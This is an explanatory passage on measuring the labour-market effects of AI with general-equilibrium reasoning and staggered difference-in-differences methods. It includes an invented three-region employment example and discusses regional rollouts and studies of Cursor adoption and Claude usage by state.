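*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) is the classic demonstration that a treatment's effect when only a few people receive it can be very different from its effect when everyone does. It uses a model of the mid-1980s American economy to simulate a $500 increase in the college tuition subsidy, funded by a tax. If graduates' wages stay fixed, as they would if only a few students got the subsidy, college attendance rises by 5.3%. If students nationwide get it and wages adjust, attendance rises by only 0.46%. Having more graduates lowers their pay relative to everyone else's, and students who foresee this have less reason to enrol.

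These numbers come from a simulation and depend on how much foresight students are assumed to have. When the researchers assumed short-sighted students, the early rise in attendance was much closer to the 5.3%. Some people would go to college with or without the subsidy, and others would never go. In the model, the subsidy still changes what both groups earn, because graduates become more plentiful and non-graduates scarcer. Heckman and colleagues therefore warn that neither group is a natural benchmark for difference-in-differences.

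If one firm stops hiring junior programmers because it uses AI, those programmers can apply elsewhere, and comparing that firm with others measures something like one-person absence at the scale of a company. The economy-wide effect could be worse, because programmers can't apply elsewhere if every firm stops hiring them. It could also be milder, for example if cheaper software led customers to order much more of it. Comparing firms doesn't show whether the economy-wide effect is worse or milder.

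### Early and late adopters

A technology often reaches some places before others, which economists call staggered adoption. Researchers can then use the places it has not yet reached as the baseline. In the invented example below, AI reaches North in 2025, South in 2026 and East in 2027. Without AI, employment would grow by two points a year in every region. AI lowers a region's employment by three points in its first year there, six in its second and nine in its third.

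| Year | North | South | East | Every region without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | 99 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 2026 | 98 | 101 | 104 | 104 |
| 2027 | 97 | 100 | 103 | 106 |

Callaway and Sant'Anna define a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. They prove that, under parallel trends, the data fix every one of these effects as long as some group never adopts. The formula, in its simplest form, is

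effect on group g at time t = (change in group g since just before it adopted) − (change in the comparison group over the same period)

For North in 2026 this gives (98 − 100) − (104 − 100) = −6, which is correct. East is the comparison group, though it adopts a year later. Callaway and Sant'Anna note that when every group eventually adopts, groups that have not yet adopted can replace a group that never adopts as the comparison.

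In 2027 no unaffected group is left for comparison. An analyst who wants East's first-year effect might compare it with North, which has had AI for longer. Employment fell by one point in both that year, so the estimate is zero, although East's employment would have been three points higher without AI. North's losses from AI were still growing, and the calculation treats that growth as the normal trend. The standard regression for such data mixes comparisons like this one with valid ones, and Callaway and Sant'Anna warn that it can give some of the true effects negative weight.

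The imputation method of the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess fills in the missing outcomes. It estimates a term for each region and a term for each year from the cases without AI, then adds them to get what a region would have done without AI. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022), a survey, explains that this also stops working when the last group adopts, because a year in which every region has AI contains no cases from which to estimate that year's term. If employment without AI would have been 103 in 2027 instead of 106, the effects would be −6, −3 and 0 instead of −9, −6 and −3, and the records would be the same. The data still show that AI reduced employment by six points more in North than in East, but not how much it reduced employment in either region. In this example, no effect lasting beyond two years is identifiable, because two years separate the first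 launch from the last.

The later years could still be estimated with one further assumption, that AI has the same effect on every region the same length of time after launch. East would then have lost three points in its first year, as North and South did, so its employment without AI would have been 106. That assumption might be reasonable for a minimum wage, but AI products keep changing. If a better model in 2027 lowered employment in every region by another two points, the calculation would put East's employment without AI at 104 instead of 106 and attribute the extra loss to the national trend.

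*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies staggered methods to open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times. It finds faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. But projects that never adopted Cursor may have used some other AI tool, so the estimates measure the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools programmers already had.

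### Launching everywhere, or one region at a time

When an AI reaches nearly everyone at once, every region is without it before the launch date and has it afterwards, so comparing regions can't reveal its effect. Economists instead have to compare people who differ in how much they are exposed to the AI or use it, as the studies of young workers do. These comparisons give the overall effect only if some group is truly unaffected.

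Comparing places with different levels of AI use can partly substitute for an unaffected comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their workers use Claude. In the states with the most use, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. But states were not randomly assigned their level of use, so those with the most may have differed in other ways that matter for young workers, including how many of their jobs went remote.

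A company that launched its AI in one region at a time, in random order, would provide much better evidence. Each region would contain both exposed and less exposed jobs, so an analyst could compare each kind with the same kind in a region still waiting for the launch. In the example with 100 jobs of each kind, the launch region has 90 exposed and 104 less exposed jobs, and the waiting region has 100 of each. The analyst would correctly estimate effects of −10 and +4, for an overall effect of −6. Spillover between the two kinds of job would not bias the comparison because it happens within the launch region.

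The launch order has to be random. If the company began where it expected the local economy to boom, that region would have outgrown the others even without the AI, which would violate parallel trends. The waiting regions also have to behave as if the AI were not coming. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), another survey, points out that the usual notation assumes this. If firms in a waiting region knew the launch date, they might well stop hiring juniors a year early, and the baseline would then include some of the AI's effect.

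Workers and customers also cross borders. If two of the four people who found new jobs in the example found them in the waiting region, the totals would be 192 and 202. The estimated loss would be ten jobs, but the country would have lost only six. Comparing large regions with few commuters reduces this error, but a country has only a few such regions, and chance differences between them could hide a modest effect.

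A company can measure the AI's effect only while some region is still waiting to get it. A rollout over 18 months could show how the AI affects hiring in its first year or so. But failing to get a first job may still affect what a person earns ten years later, and measuring that would require keeping the AI out of at least one region for the whole decade.
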